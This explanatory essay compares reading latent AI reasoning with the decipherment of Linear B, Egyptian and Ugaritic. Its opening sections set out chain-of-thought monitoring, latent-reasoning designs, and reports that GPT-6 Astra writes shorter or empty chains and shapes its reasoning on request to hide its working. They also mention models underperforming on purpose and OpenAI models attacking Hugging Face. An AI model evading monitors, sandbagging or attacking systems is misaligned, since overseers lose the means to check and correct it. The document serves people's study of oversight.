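# What the decipherment of lost scripts and research on emergent communication teach about reading latent AI reasoning

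## What is latent reasoning, and why compare it with a lost script?

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that a language model does in lists of numbers or invented symbols instead of readable text. Most AI models that solve hard problems first write out their working in something close to ordinary English, and their developers read that working to check on them. Several research groups have built models that skip some or all of the writing. Anyone overseeing such a model faces a code that no person can read. This problem is familiar from two older fields: the decipherment of lost scripts, such as the Linear B tablets of Bronze Age Greece, and experiments on the codes that neural networks invent when they have to cooperate. Whether the methods of these fields apply to latent reasoning depends on what kind of code it is, which in turn depends on how the models work.

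### Tokens, activations and the chain of thought

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, often more than 100,000 long. For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and another step transforms the result. The vector the model computes at one position and one layer is called an activation.

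After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing it with the activation at the final position. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again at the first layer. The draw reduces thousands of numbers to a single token, which discards nearly everything in the activation.

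One trip through the stack allows only a limited number of computations in a row, which researchers call its depth. A model can get round this limit by writing an intermediate result as text, which it then takes as input for the next trip. This text is called the chain of thought, and Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares writing it to jotting down working in a maths exam.

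Chains of thought are useful to overseers because actions alone can be ambiguous. A model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability or may be underperforming on purpose, and a log of its actions often looks the same either way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading the chain as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs. Reading it also helped after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models, in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said the chains of thought were one of the few ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

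There are two reasons to believe the notes. First, the model initially learned to predict human writing, so its tokens should mean roughly what they mean to people. Second, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company's later training rewards the outcome of the reasoning and tries to leave the reasoning itself alone, so that the model has no direct incentive from training to hide anything there. The notes may still be incomplete, because a model can compute things that it never writes down.

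In July 2025 around forty researchers, including Pachocki, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations published a position paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the chain can detect what the model is doing. They also asked developers to publish the results with each model and weigh them before training or releasing it.

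### How reasoning leaves the text

The most direct departure is to skip the random draw of a token. Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, instead feeds the last layer's activation straight back in as the next input. After several of these latent vectors, the model returns to ordinary text and gives its answer. Training starts with a model that has learned to write out its reasoning. It replaces the first step of each written solution with latent vectors, then replaces more steps until little or no written reasoning remains. Because no random draw interrupts the computation, the error signal from the answer flows back through the vectors and adjusts the model to make them more useful for what follows, without rewarding them for staying close to words.

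CODI, from 2025, keeps the feedback loop but trains the model by self-distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and in self-distillation a single network is both teacher and student. As teacher, the network learns to solve a problem with the reasoning written out. As student, it gets the same problem and produces a short run of latent vectors before answering. Training also penalizes any difference between the teacher's and student's activations at the token just before the answer. The written solution therefore guides which activations the latent vectors lead to, but doesn't specify what each vector represents.

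A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It has two opening layers, four layers that repeat, and two closing layers. Each loop combines the output of the opening layers with the result of the previous loop. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so users can choose 8, 32 or 64. On a test of everyday inference, the gains mostly stopped after about eight loops, while school mathematics and programming benefited from more. Such a model can still write a chain of thought, because the loops happen between one written token and the next.

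The commercial case for looping is easy to exaggerate. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka points out that a repeated layer takes as much compute to run as a new one, and that looping mainly saves memory. He describes a September 2026 comparison that held compute per token, total size and memory for past tokens roughly equal. In it, looping saved an estimated 6.8% to 18% of training compute, which is still enough for a developer to want it.

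Other researchers keep the draw but add abstract tokens to the vocabulary, new symbols with no meaning until training gives them a use.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* puts these designs on one scale. It builds on a measure from Google DeepMind: the longest chain of computation that never passes through readable text. For a standard model the result is roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ of the vector length + log₂ of the text length + 17),

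with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens comes out at 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920 operations. If the same model took 1,000 latent steps in the manner of Coconut, the figure would be close to five million. Redwood Research found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

| Design | What goes into the next step | What a person can still read | Longest unread computation |
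|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | An ordinary token | The chain and the answer | One pass through the layers |
| Coconut, CODI | The last activation | The answer | One pass, times the number of latent steps |
| Recurrent depth | The output of the repeated layers | Any chain the model writes, and the answer | One loop, times the number of loops |
| Abstract tokens | An invented token | The answer | One pass, times the number of abstract tokens |

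### How much a vector can hold

Articles on latent reasoning often compare the raw capacity of a token with that of a latent vector. A token drawn from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most log₂(131,072) = 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. By that arithmetic, a single latent vector could hold several pages of text.

A latent vector almost certainly carries less usable information than its 65,536 bits of storage suggest, because many of those bits hold the last decimal places of numbers, which later layers can hardly distinguish from noise. Comparing that figure with the 17 bits of a written token also leaves out most of what an ordinary model has to work with. The model can consult all the hundreds or thousands of tokens in a written chain, and attention also gives it access to the activations behind them. But the token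 is the only route from the model's last layer back to its first, so depth is a better guide than bit count to what latent reasoning adds.

Experiments also suggest that a wide channel doesn't guarantee that training will make much use of it. Coconut used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 whose vectors can carry about 1,600 times as much information as a token. The latent version needed between a third and a tenth as many reasoning steps as the written one, a far smaller reduction than 1,600-fold. Raschka describes an August 2026 model that feeds its last activation back alongside each written token. It wrote shorter chains on a mathematics test at equal or better accuracy, but the shortening disappeared once the model had been trained to follow instructions.

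### Where deployed models stand

Anyone can inspect some looped models because they are public. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, runs 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. The argument in September 2026 was about a far more powerful system.

On 1 September, two days before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique, recurrent depth, would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim notes that the report relied on an anonymous source. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki soon replied that the reporting was confused, and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023.

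He did not deny the looping. Kahn goes further, reporting that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which is nearly an admission. But the statement Raschka reproduces mentions only depth, and a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit it equally well. Writing the week after the release, Raschka thought looping was highly likely but still officially unconfirmed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), last revised on 29 September, does not mention layers or loops in its section on training.

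By contrast, OpenAI has confirmed the loss of monitorability by measuring it, and the system card reports a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter chains, sometimes empty ones, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. On two test sets, the gap remained even when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. Astra can also shape its chain on request far better than its predecessors. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about how to write them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a complex task inside innocent-looking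 text, so this evasion may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

It is not settled whether looping caused any of this. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's control over its chain. But the card links the extra control to a growing ability to solve problems with no chain at all, and OpenAI's statement does not rule out architecture as a cause of that ability. Pachocki's essay attributes the ability to better pretraining, the early phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He also attributes the decline to models becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning, and to that reasoning now being mixed with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. Raschka adds that stronger models have generally needed fewer written steps. Redwood Research, however, considers the public evidence consistent with greater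 depth being a significant contributor. Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without knowing the architecture.

One of the critics' several replies to the figure itself was that it may leave something out. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to counting loops per token. If the loops share their stored attention data, unread computation might build up from token to token, and a small number of loops would then offer little reassurance.

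Another was that a factor of two is not small. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a more reassuring post on the same forum, cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. At that rate, twice the layers would increase the length roughly sixfold. According to the post, the estimate is shaky, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Still, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that, without a chain of thought, Astra completes half of the tasks that take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

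The remaining worry was that future models might use many more loops. A developer can train a looped model with few loops and raise the number later, which takes much less compute than training a deeper model from scratch. The reassuring post's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops. It also points out that larger published models have used fewer loops, so running hundreds per token may never be worthwhile. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

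### Known language or unknown language?

Scholars classify decipherment problems by whether the script, the language, or both are unknown. Evidence that would solve one kind of problem may be useless for another.

When an unknown script records a known language, the decipherer can look for patterns in the signs that match the language's common and rare sounds, typical endings and vocabulary. The proposed sound values then face a demanding test, because they have to produce real words and sensible grammar in text after text. Etruscan presents the opposite problem. Its letters come from the Greek alphabet, so scholars can pronounce the inscriptions, but the language has no well-understood relative and much of its vocabulary is still obscure. To work out the meanings, a decipherer needs an anchor, some outside knowledge that ties the text to something familiar, such as a bilingual inscription,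 a place name or a picture beside the words. Both the script and the language are unknown for the Indus signs of South Asia, and scholars disagree about whether the signs record a language at all.

Decipherers may not know at first whether an unknown script records a known language. Linear B seemed to record an unknown language until it turned out to be Greek.

For latent reasoning, the script is the way vectors encode steps, and the language is the set of steps and concepts they encode. The vectors may hold the same intermediate results that the model would otherwise have written. Researchers can then check a reading against written working for the same problem, much as a decipherer checks whether a reading produces real words. If the vectors instead hold steps with no ready equivalent in English, researchers have no such text and must rely on evidence about what produces a vector and how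 altering it changes the answer.

Coconut and CODI are closer to the case of a known language. Both learn from written solutions, and CODI is also trained to match the end of its latent run to the end of a written one. The looped models with public weights may belong here too. A reader who experimented with Ouro reported, in a comment under the more reassuring post, that for over 95% of tokens the output was the same after every loop. But this resemblance comes from the training, and other training could remove it. Redwood Research worries in particular about letting error signals flow through the vectors, since that can push them towards whatever works and away from anything with a human meaning. The more a developer rewards only the final answer, the less reason there is to expect a human language underneath. Abstract tokens carry the same risk, though a person can at least count them.

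Astra fits neither description well. Its written reasoning is in English, and the difficulty is that much of its computation is never written down. The passage about sunlight on a desk can be read without deciphering, but even a perfect reading would reveal nothing about how the model found the answer.

The closest precedent for reading codes with no human language behind them is the study of emergent communication, the codes that neural agents develop when they are rewarded for completing a shared task. In a typical experiment, called a referential game, a speaker sends a message about an object and a listener uses it to pick that object from several. The researcher therefore knows which object each message was about, even when people can't understand its signs.

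## How was Linear B read without a bilingual text?

Linear B is the script that palace clerks in Crete and mainland Greece used for their accounts in the Late Bronze Age. The British archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging up thousands of clay tablets written in it at Knossos in 1900, but nobody could read them for half a century. No one had found a text with a translation beside it, like the Rosetta Stone for Egyptian. Michael Ventris, an architect, deciphered the script in 1952. He used a method he owed largely to the American classicist Alice Kober, working out how the signs were related to one another before deciding how any of them sounded.

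### What scholars knew before they could read a sign

Most of the writing consists of words of two to eight signs, separated by small vertical bars. Chadwick (1970), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, counts about 89 different signs in these words. (John Chadwick was a Cambridge classicist who became Ventris's partner, so his account is well informed but not neutral.) According to Braović, Krstinić and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean*, alphabets have at most 36 signs, while pure syllabaries, whose signs each stand for a syllable, have 40 to 90. Scripts with a sign for every word need hundreds or thousands. Many would-be decipherers ignored this evidence, but it meant that Linear B was almost certainly a syllabary. It was probably a simple one, whose signs stood either for a vowel or for a consonant followed by a vowel,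 such as *a*, *ti* or *no*.

Other signs, which scholars call ideograms, stood alone in front of a numeral and represented a thing rather than a sound. Many were recognisable pictures of men, women, horses, tripods or swords. The numerals were also easy to read, with vertical strokes for units, horizontal strokes for tens and circles for hundreds. So the tablets were plainly lists and inventories, and scholars could often tell what kind of word was on them. A single word followed by MAN and the number 1 was a man's name. A word that appeared on several tablets before MAN and a larger number was probably an occupation. The word in front of the sum of a column of numbers had to mean "total".

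The word for "total" had two forms, written with signs that scholars number 05-12 and 05-31. Kober showed that scribes used one form for men and one class of animals, and the other for women and another class of animals. The language therefore had grammatical gender. Two more words, 70-42 and 70-54, followed entries for groups of women, and scholars took them to mean "boy" and "girl", though they disagreed about which was which.

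None of this showed how a word sounded, but it gave some words a rough meaning that did not depend on any theory about sounds. As Chadwick points out, this made it useful later for checking proposed readings. For example, if a word is used like the name of an occupation, the reading "cowherds" gains support, while "cheese" is probably wrong.

### Why the list of signs had to come first

To count signs or compare words, a scholar has to know when two marks are the same sign. Readers of English recognise an *a* in different people's handwriting because they already know the alphabet, but someone studying an unknown script can't be sure whether a rare mark is a separate sign or a clerk's odd version of a common one. Kober (1948), in *The Minoan Scripts*, complained that each scholar used a different list of signs, and that they disagreed on how many there were and even on whether some existed.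 She admitted that she had printed two wrong words, one because a photograph had misled her.

Emmett Bennett cleared up most of this confusion. The American archaeologist Carl Blegen had found about 600 tablets at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, in 1939, and he gave them to Bennett, his student, to edit. Bennett compared examples of each sign to establish how much it varied, and so which marks were separate signs. His 1947 thesis and 1951 edition of the Pylos tablets gave everyone a reliable list of signs. Palaima (2017), in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*, describes this as removing noise from the data, and mentions that Bennett had worked on coded Japanese messages during the Second World War. Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) considers this work probably the most overlooked achievement in popular accounts.

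Identifying the signs correctly mattered because the rest of the decipherment depended on small differences between otherwise identical words. A scholar who mistakes two versions of one sign for two signs will see a change of ending where there is none, and one who merges two signs will miss a real change.

### Kober's sets of words

Kober taught at Brooklyn College and studied Linear B in her spare time. She refused to guess at the signs' sounds. Others had tried to take them from the Cypriot syllabary, a later script that scholars could already read because Greeks on Cyprus had used it. Kober was unconvinced because she counted fewer than 15 clear matches, or perhaps 30 on a generous reading, among at least 120 Cypriot signs and variants and well over 300 signs in the various Cretan scripts.

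She looked instead for inflection, the change in a word's ending that marks its grammatical role. She made her case in *Evidence of Inflection in the "Chariot" Tablets from Knossos* (1945) and *Inflection in Linear Class B* (1946), and in the 1948 article she drew out what it implied about the signs. Certain words had one ending in one kind of list and a different ending in another, so regularly that she could predict the change. Some came in sets of three, now known as Kober's triplets. One set looks like this, with the sounds that Ventris found later in the last column:

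| Form | Signs | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 08-73-30-12 | a-mi-ni-so |
| Long, first ending | 08-73-30-41-36 | a-mi-ni-si-jo |
| Long, second ending | 08-73-30-41-57 | a-mi-ni-si-ja |

A scholar who has only the middle column can still infer that two of the signs probably share a consonant. All three words begin 08-73-30, so these signs belong to an unchanging stem. The next sign is 12 in the short form and 41 in the long ones. Suppose the language works like Latin or Italian, where the stem often ends in a consonant and the ending begins with a vowel. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* gives the example of Italian *buono* and *buona*, "good", which a scribe using a syllabary would have to write *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. The last sign changes only because its vowel does. By the same reasoning, 12 and 41 should share a consonant and differ in their vowel.

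A second set of words follows the same pattern, but has 05 in place of 12 and 37 in place of 41. So 05 and 37 should also share a consonant. And since both sets take the same endings, 12 and 05 should share one vowel, and 41 and 37 another. These four inferences fit into a small grid:

| | First vowel | Second vowel |
|---|---|---|
| **First consonant** | 12 | 41 |
| **Second consonant** | 05 | 37 |

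The signs turned out to stand for *so*, *si*, *to* and *ti*. Kober built her grid without knowing any of these sounds. The published version had five consonants and two vowels. Palaima reports that by the time she died in 1950, she had correctly placed about twenty signs in a private grid.

Kober acknowledged that her grid assumed that the script was a simple syllabary, that the stem ended partway through a sign, and that all the words in the grid took the same endings. She called these assumptions unprovable and wrote that the grid therefore had "no validity". But she added that a much larger grid built in the same way might prove the assumptions right if its parts confirmed one another.

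The second assumption could easily have been wrong. Japanese, for example, marks a noun's role with a separate particle after it, so a change of particle gives no evidence about the consonant before it. Ventris later found evidence that the language of the tablets didn't work this way. Its nouns fell into several classes with different endings, as Latin nouns do, whereas Japanese nouns all take the same few particles.

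### Ventris enlarges the grid

Ventris had been fascinated by Linear B since his schooldays. At 18 he published an article proposing that its language was related to Etruscan, an idea he held for the next twelve years. In early 1950 he sent a questionnaire to a dozen specialists, though Kober had told him it was a waste of time. Ten answered, and they agreed on so little that the result supported her view. No one seriously suggested that the language was Greek. Over the next two years Ventris sent colleagues twenty "Work Notes", 176 pages in all. He left his mistakes in, so historians can follow what he did.

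Bennett's edition gave Ventris enough reliable text to count how often each sign came at the beginning, middle or end of a word. Signs 08 and 38 were very common at the beginning and rare elsewhere, as expected for plain vowels in this kind of script. Inside a word, most vowels follow a consonant and share a sign with it, but a word that starts with a vowel must be written with a vowel sign first. Ventris could check this against the Cypriot inscriptions, where the signs for *a* and *e* have the same distribution. He suspected that a third sign, 61, was also a vowel.

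Scribes' corrections also helped. On one tablet, a scribe began a man's name with sign 38 and then changed it to sign 28, leaving the first sign visible in the clay. People who misspell a word usually write something that sounds similar, so the two signs probably shared a sound.

Word endings were still the most productive evidence. In August 1951 Ventris listed 159 words from Pylos whose endings seemed to change. Some changed with gender, which he could see from the pictures of men and women beside the words. In these words, the signs 02, 12, 36 and 42 in the masculine corresponded to 60, 31, 57 and 54 in the feminine. If all such words formed the feminine in the same way, as Latin *bonus* and *servus* become *bona* and *serva*, then the four masculine signs shared one vowel and the four feminine signs another. Each pair, such as 12 and 31, also shared a consonant. The signs are now read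 as *ro, so, jo, wo* and *ra, sa, ja, wa*.

By 28 September 1951 Ventris had arranged the signs in five columns for the vowels and fifteen rows for the consonants. He wrote that once someone identified a few sound values, the rest would more or less follow. His arrangement of the signs was much better than the sounds he gave them. In February 1952 he tried out some sounds, mostly to suit Etruscan, and got four vowels right but only about six of the consonant rows.

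Palaima criticises Chadwick for making the solution look inevitable, when Ventris was forcing Etruscan values onto the signs until the last few months. The criticism is fair, but it also shows the strength of the grid. Because the grid did not depend on the language, Ventris could be wrong about the language for years without spoiling the grid.

### From place names to Greek

To get from relations to sounds, Ventris had to guess what some of the words were. Kober's triplets belonged to a group of words that headed lists of many different goods, often in a fixed order, and were not personal names. About a dozen of them at each site made up a disproportionate share of the entries. In similar accounts from Ugarit, a Bronze Age city in Syria, such words were the names of towns and corporations. Ventris supposed that these were towns too, and that the longer forms were adjectives, like "Athenian"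 beside "Athens". Kober had not taken this step. It was attractive because place names often remain in use after the language of the people who coined them has died out, so some of the towns near Knossos might have kept their names into classical times, whatever language the clerks had spoken.

Ventris tried this in Work Note 20, dated 1 June 1952, which he called "a frivolous digression". He began with three values. Sign 08 was probably *a*, because it was so common at the beginning of words. The other two came from the Cypriot syllabary, in which *na* looks like 06 and *ti* looks like 37. Kober distrusted this kind of resemblance, but Ventris used it sparingly, and the grid made each guess risky. If 06 was *na*, every sign in its row had to begin with *n*, and if 37 was *ti*, every sign in its column had to end in *i*. A wrong guess would spoil many words at once. Palaima notes that Ventris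 later credited Kober's method with this "chain reaction", because it ruled out giving sounds to a few words at random.

Sign 30 stood where the row of 06 met the column of 37, so it had to be *ni*. Ventris then looked for Amnisos, which Homer mentions and which was the harbour town of Knossos. A script with no signs for single consonants would spell the name something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Only one suitable word in the tablets, 08-73-30-12, began with 08 and had 30 as its third sign. Its second sign, 73, was already in the *i* column, as *mi* required. So 73 was *mi* and 12 was *so*.

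That made sign 12's column the *o* column. Sign 52 was in this column and in the *n* row, so it was *no*. Another common place name, 70-52-12, now read *?o-no-so*, which was almost certainly Knossos. The table below shows part of the grid after these steps.

| Row | Column *i* | Column *o* | Column *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 30 = *ni*, from the grid | 52 = *no*, from the grid | 06 = *na*, from Cypriot |
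| *s* | 41 = *si*, from the grid | 12 = *so*, from Amnisos | 31 = *sa*, from the grid |
| *t* | 37 = *ti*, from Cypriot | 05 = *to*, from the grid | |
| *m* | 73 = *mi*, from Amnisos | | |
| *k* | | 70 = *ko*, from Knossos | |

The place names did not show which language the tablets were in, since both Greeks and non-Greeks could have called a town Knossos. The next word Ventris found, a commodity name that looked like "coriander", did not identify the language either, because Greek had probably borrowed the word. The word for "total" was better evidence for Greek. With these sound values, its two forms, 05-12 and 05-31, read *to-so* and *to-sa*, very close to the masculine and feminine Greek for "so much". Ventris had not used this word to find the values, and its meaning had been clear for years from the sums beside it.

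"Boy" and "girl", 70-42 and 70-54, also began with *ko*. The classical Greek for "boy" is *koros* or *kouros*, and philologists had worked out from its dialect forms that it must once have been *korwos*. The words on the tablets would fit as *ko-wo* and *ko-wa* if the scribes left out the *r*. This reading revealed a mistake in the grid, because 42 had to go in the *o* column, where Ventris had put 10. When he moved 10, it became a plain *u*, and a puzzling set of endings became *-e-u*, *-e-wo* and *-e-we*. These are close to the endings of Greek nouns in *-eus*, with the old genitive *-ewos*.

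Ventris did not trust the result, and he ended the note by predicting that this line of work would lead to a dead end or to absurdities. One reason was that a sign he had correctly identified as a suffix meaning "and", like the Latin *-que*, did not fit the Greek *te*. He had not allowed for how old this Greek was. The sign is now read as *-qe*, whose first sound had disappeared from Greek by classical times.

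Within weeks he had changed his mind, and on 1 July 1952 he announced on BBC radio that the tablets were in Greek. Chadwick heard the broadcast, got hold of the grid, and spent four days transcribing tablets. He found 23 plausible Greek words, some of them new to Ventris. The two men had also separately arrived at the same values for some further signs. This showed that someone other than Ventris could use the system to find new words, though it was not fully independent confirmation, since Chadwick had started from Ventris's grid.

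### The tripod tablet

In *Evidence for Greek Dialect in the Mycenaean Archives* (1953), Ventris and Chadwick gave values for 65 signs, seven of them tentative, and set out the spelling rules that a Greek reading required. The scribes did not distinguish *l* from *r*, or *k* from *g* and *kh*. They also left out *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* and *s* at the end of a word or before another consonant, so *po-me* stands for *poimen*, "shepherd". Chadwick calls these rules unexpected and unwelcome. They made Greek words easier to find, so each word found was weaker evidence that the language was Greek.

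The best test came before the article was published. Blegen had found more tablets at Pylos in 1952, but they needed cleaning, and no one examined them properly until the following spring. He then tried Ventris's values on some of them and wrote to him in May 1953 about a tablet now called Ta 641. The tablet lists vessels, each with a description in words, a picture and a number.

| Picture and number | Words on the tablet | Meaning in Greek |
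|---|---|---|
| Tripod cauldrons, 2 | *ti-ri-po-de* | Two tripods |
| Tripod cauldron, 1 | *ti-ri-po* | Tripod |
| Vessel with four handles | *qe-to-ro-we* | Four-eared |
| Vessel with three handles | *ti-ri-jo-we* | Three-eared |
| Vessel with no handles | *a-no-we* | Without ears |

"Ear" was the usual Greek word for a pot's handle. The tablet is persuasive because the words had to match the pictures in the kind of vessel and the number of handles, and even use the special form that early Greek had for two of a thing. Ventris had fixed the values before anyone tried to read the tablet, so he could not have adjusted them to fit. The tablet finally convinced Bennett, who had been wavering for months.

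Some parts of the tablet were less clear. Three narrow-necked jars are labelled *qe-to*, for which there was no obvious Greek word. One entry has the form for two vessels beside the number 1, which Chadwick attributes to a slip by the scribe. Scholars had several possible translations for the descriptions of the tripods but no good way to choose between them.

### The critics

A. J. Beattie, Professor of Greek at Edinburgh and one of Chadwick's former teachers, was not persuaded. According to *PY Ta 641*, an encyclopaedia article on the tablet, he conceded that the tablet had probably done more than anything else to win over classical scholars. But he argued that the words matched the pictures by chance, and that the many readings allowed by the spelling rules made such a match more likely.

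Beattie set out his wider case in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* (1956). Ventris had been struck that an eight-sign word read *e-te-wo-ke-re-we-i-jo*, "son of Eteocles", when the syllables could have combined in 200 billion other ways. Beattie replied that with 200 billion variations anything may happen. He also objected that three names in a list of herbs and spices, a third of the list, had the wrong spelling for the Greek plants they were supposed to be.

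He also made the more basic complaint that readers could not tell which words Ventris had used to find the values, so the words that made sense might simply be the ones Ventris had put in. Chadwick accepted some of the blame, because the 1953 article had left out the undeciphered grid and explained the order of discovery badly. But he answered that it doesn't matter which words go in, provided that the same signs recur in others. In his English example, a code has two nouns, XYZ and ZYX, two verbs, XY and ZY, and two adjectives, XYYZ and YZZ. Anyone who guesses that XYZ is "god" gets "dog", "go", "do", "good" and "odd" without any further choices, while a wrong guess would produce nonsense.

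Linear B is less tidy than this because its spelling is loose. Chadwick reports that critics calculated that a sign such as *ka* could stand for as many as 70 different syllables, which would give a three-sign word 70³ = 343,000 possible readings. He replied that many of these combinations exclude one another, that most of the rest are not Greek words, and that the context rules out more. Palaima adds that the Cypriot syllabary has many of the same ambiguities, yet people wrote Greek in it for at least 500 years.

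Beattie's argument has force against a single word with no context to fix its meaning. It is much weaker against a word next to a picture of a tripod, and weaker still against several such words in a row.

Ernst Grumach, a scholar in Berlin, raised a different possibility, that the rules might be a device for making foreign words look Greek. The grammar is the best evidence against this. Words in *-o* form a genitive in *-o-jo*, which matches an old genitive in Homer. The tablets also contain forms that philologists had predicted but that no Greek text preserves. For instance, they had explained the classical plural of "larger" as a contraction of a lost form ending in *-oes*, and the tablets have *me-zo-e*. Rules that only made foreign words look Greek would hardly produce these lost forms.

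### What is still unread

Ventris had values for only about two-thirds of the signs at the time of his broadcast. According to Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, nearly one-sixth still have no certain value, in most cases because too few examples survive. Knowing the language and almost all of the script doesn't help much with a sign that appears in too few words to test a guess.

Many of the words that scholars can pronounce are also hard to check. Chadwick estimates that at least 65% of the usable words are proper names. These mostly have to be guessed at from Greek names recorded centuries later, and some are not Greek.

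Even a good translation can leave the purpose of a text unclear. One tablet from Pylos lists 14 women as slaves of the priestess "on account of sacred gold". Every word is clear, but no one knows what the gold was or why it required slaves, because the clerk was writing for people who didn't need to be told.

### What each step needed

Kober wrote that no one could decipher an unknown language in an unknown script, even with a bilingual text, and that scholars had to remove one of the unknowns first. This was still true with Ventris's grid, which took him as far as anyone could go using only the tablets and some general assumptions about how syllabaries and endings work. To find the sounds, he needed evidence from outside the tablets, which came from a related script, the names of towns and, in the end, a language that scholars already knew.

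| Step | What it needed | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the script and the texts | A count of the signs, word dividers, numerals, pictures | A syllabary used for lists, and rough meanings for some words |
| Establish the list of signs | Many examples of each sign in different hands | Reliable counts and comparisons |
| Find related signs | Words that recur with different endings, and the assumption that endings work as in Latin | Signs that share a consonant or a vowel |
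| Find the plain vowels | Enough text to count the position of each sign | A likely value for *a* |
| Fix the first sounds | Two signs from the Cypriot syllabary and the names of Cretan towns | Values that spread along the rows and columns |
| Identify the language | Detailed knowledge of Greek and its early history | Words, endings and spelling rules |
| Test the reading | New tablets with pictures beside the words | Agreement that Ventris could not have arranged |

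## What made other scripts readable, and how is a reading proved right?

Linear B was typical in needing an anchor, meaning evidence from outside its own texts. According to Ars Technica's *What happens when you put AI to work deciphering lost languages?* (2026), every deciphered ancient language had one, usually a bilingual text or a known related language. Some anchors, such as royal names, can give the sounds of a few signs, but a decipherer who knows only the sounds still needs a language in which the readings make sense.

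### Names, related languages and a misunderstood alphabet

The Rosetta Stone, which French soldiers found in Egypt in 1799, carries a decree of 196 BCE in hieroglyphs, in a cursive Egyptian script called demotic, and in Greek. Scholars could read the Greek, so they knew roughly what the hieroglyphs meant as a whole, but they couldn't tell which signs matched which words. They could start with royal names, because a foreign king's name sounds much the same in any language and Egyptian scribes drew an oval, called a cartouche, around the names of rulers. According to Perono Cacciafoco's *The lonely life of a glyph-breaker*, the English polymath Thomas Young used the Greek text in 1814 to identify the names of Greek rulers, including Ptolemy. Scholars could then check the signs against Cleopatra's name on an obelisk, where the signs for *p*, *o* and *l* from Ptolemy's name appeared in the right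 places.

This left open whether Egyptians also spelled their own words by sound. Young believed they did so only for foreign names. In 1822 Jean-François Champollion tried a cartouche that contained a sun disc, an unknown sign, and two signs he already read as *s*. He knew Coptic, the language of the Egyptian church, in which the word for "sun" is *ra*. If the unknown sign was *m*, the name was Ra-m-s-s, or Ramses, a pharaoh known from historical sources. (The sign actually stands for *ms*. It also appears on the Rosetta Stone where the Greek mentions a birthday, and the Coptic for "give birth" is *mise*.) Champollion concluded that Coptic was a late form of Egyptian. He could now look for Coptic words throughout the inscriptions, most of which had no Greek beside them.

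Ugaritic took far less time and needed no bilingual text. In 1929 excavators at Ras Shamra, on the Syrian coast, found clay tablets in an unknown script with only 30 signs and a small wedge between words. So few signs meant an alphabet, and the location suggested a Semitic language, related to Hebrew and Phoenician. The German scholar Hans Bauer listed the signs that often served as prefixes, suffixes or one-letter words. Only a few consonants can fill each of these roles in a Semitic language, so comparing the lists narrowed down the candidates. He then searched for words he expected the tablets to contain, such as *mlk*, "king", and *bn*, "son". Within days, in April 1930, he had proposed values for most of the signs. Some were wrong, but the French scholar Édouard Dhorme corrected several, and by the following year scholars could read the tablets.

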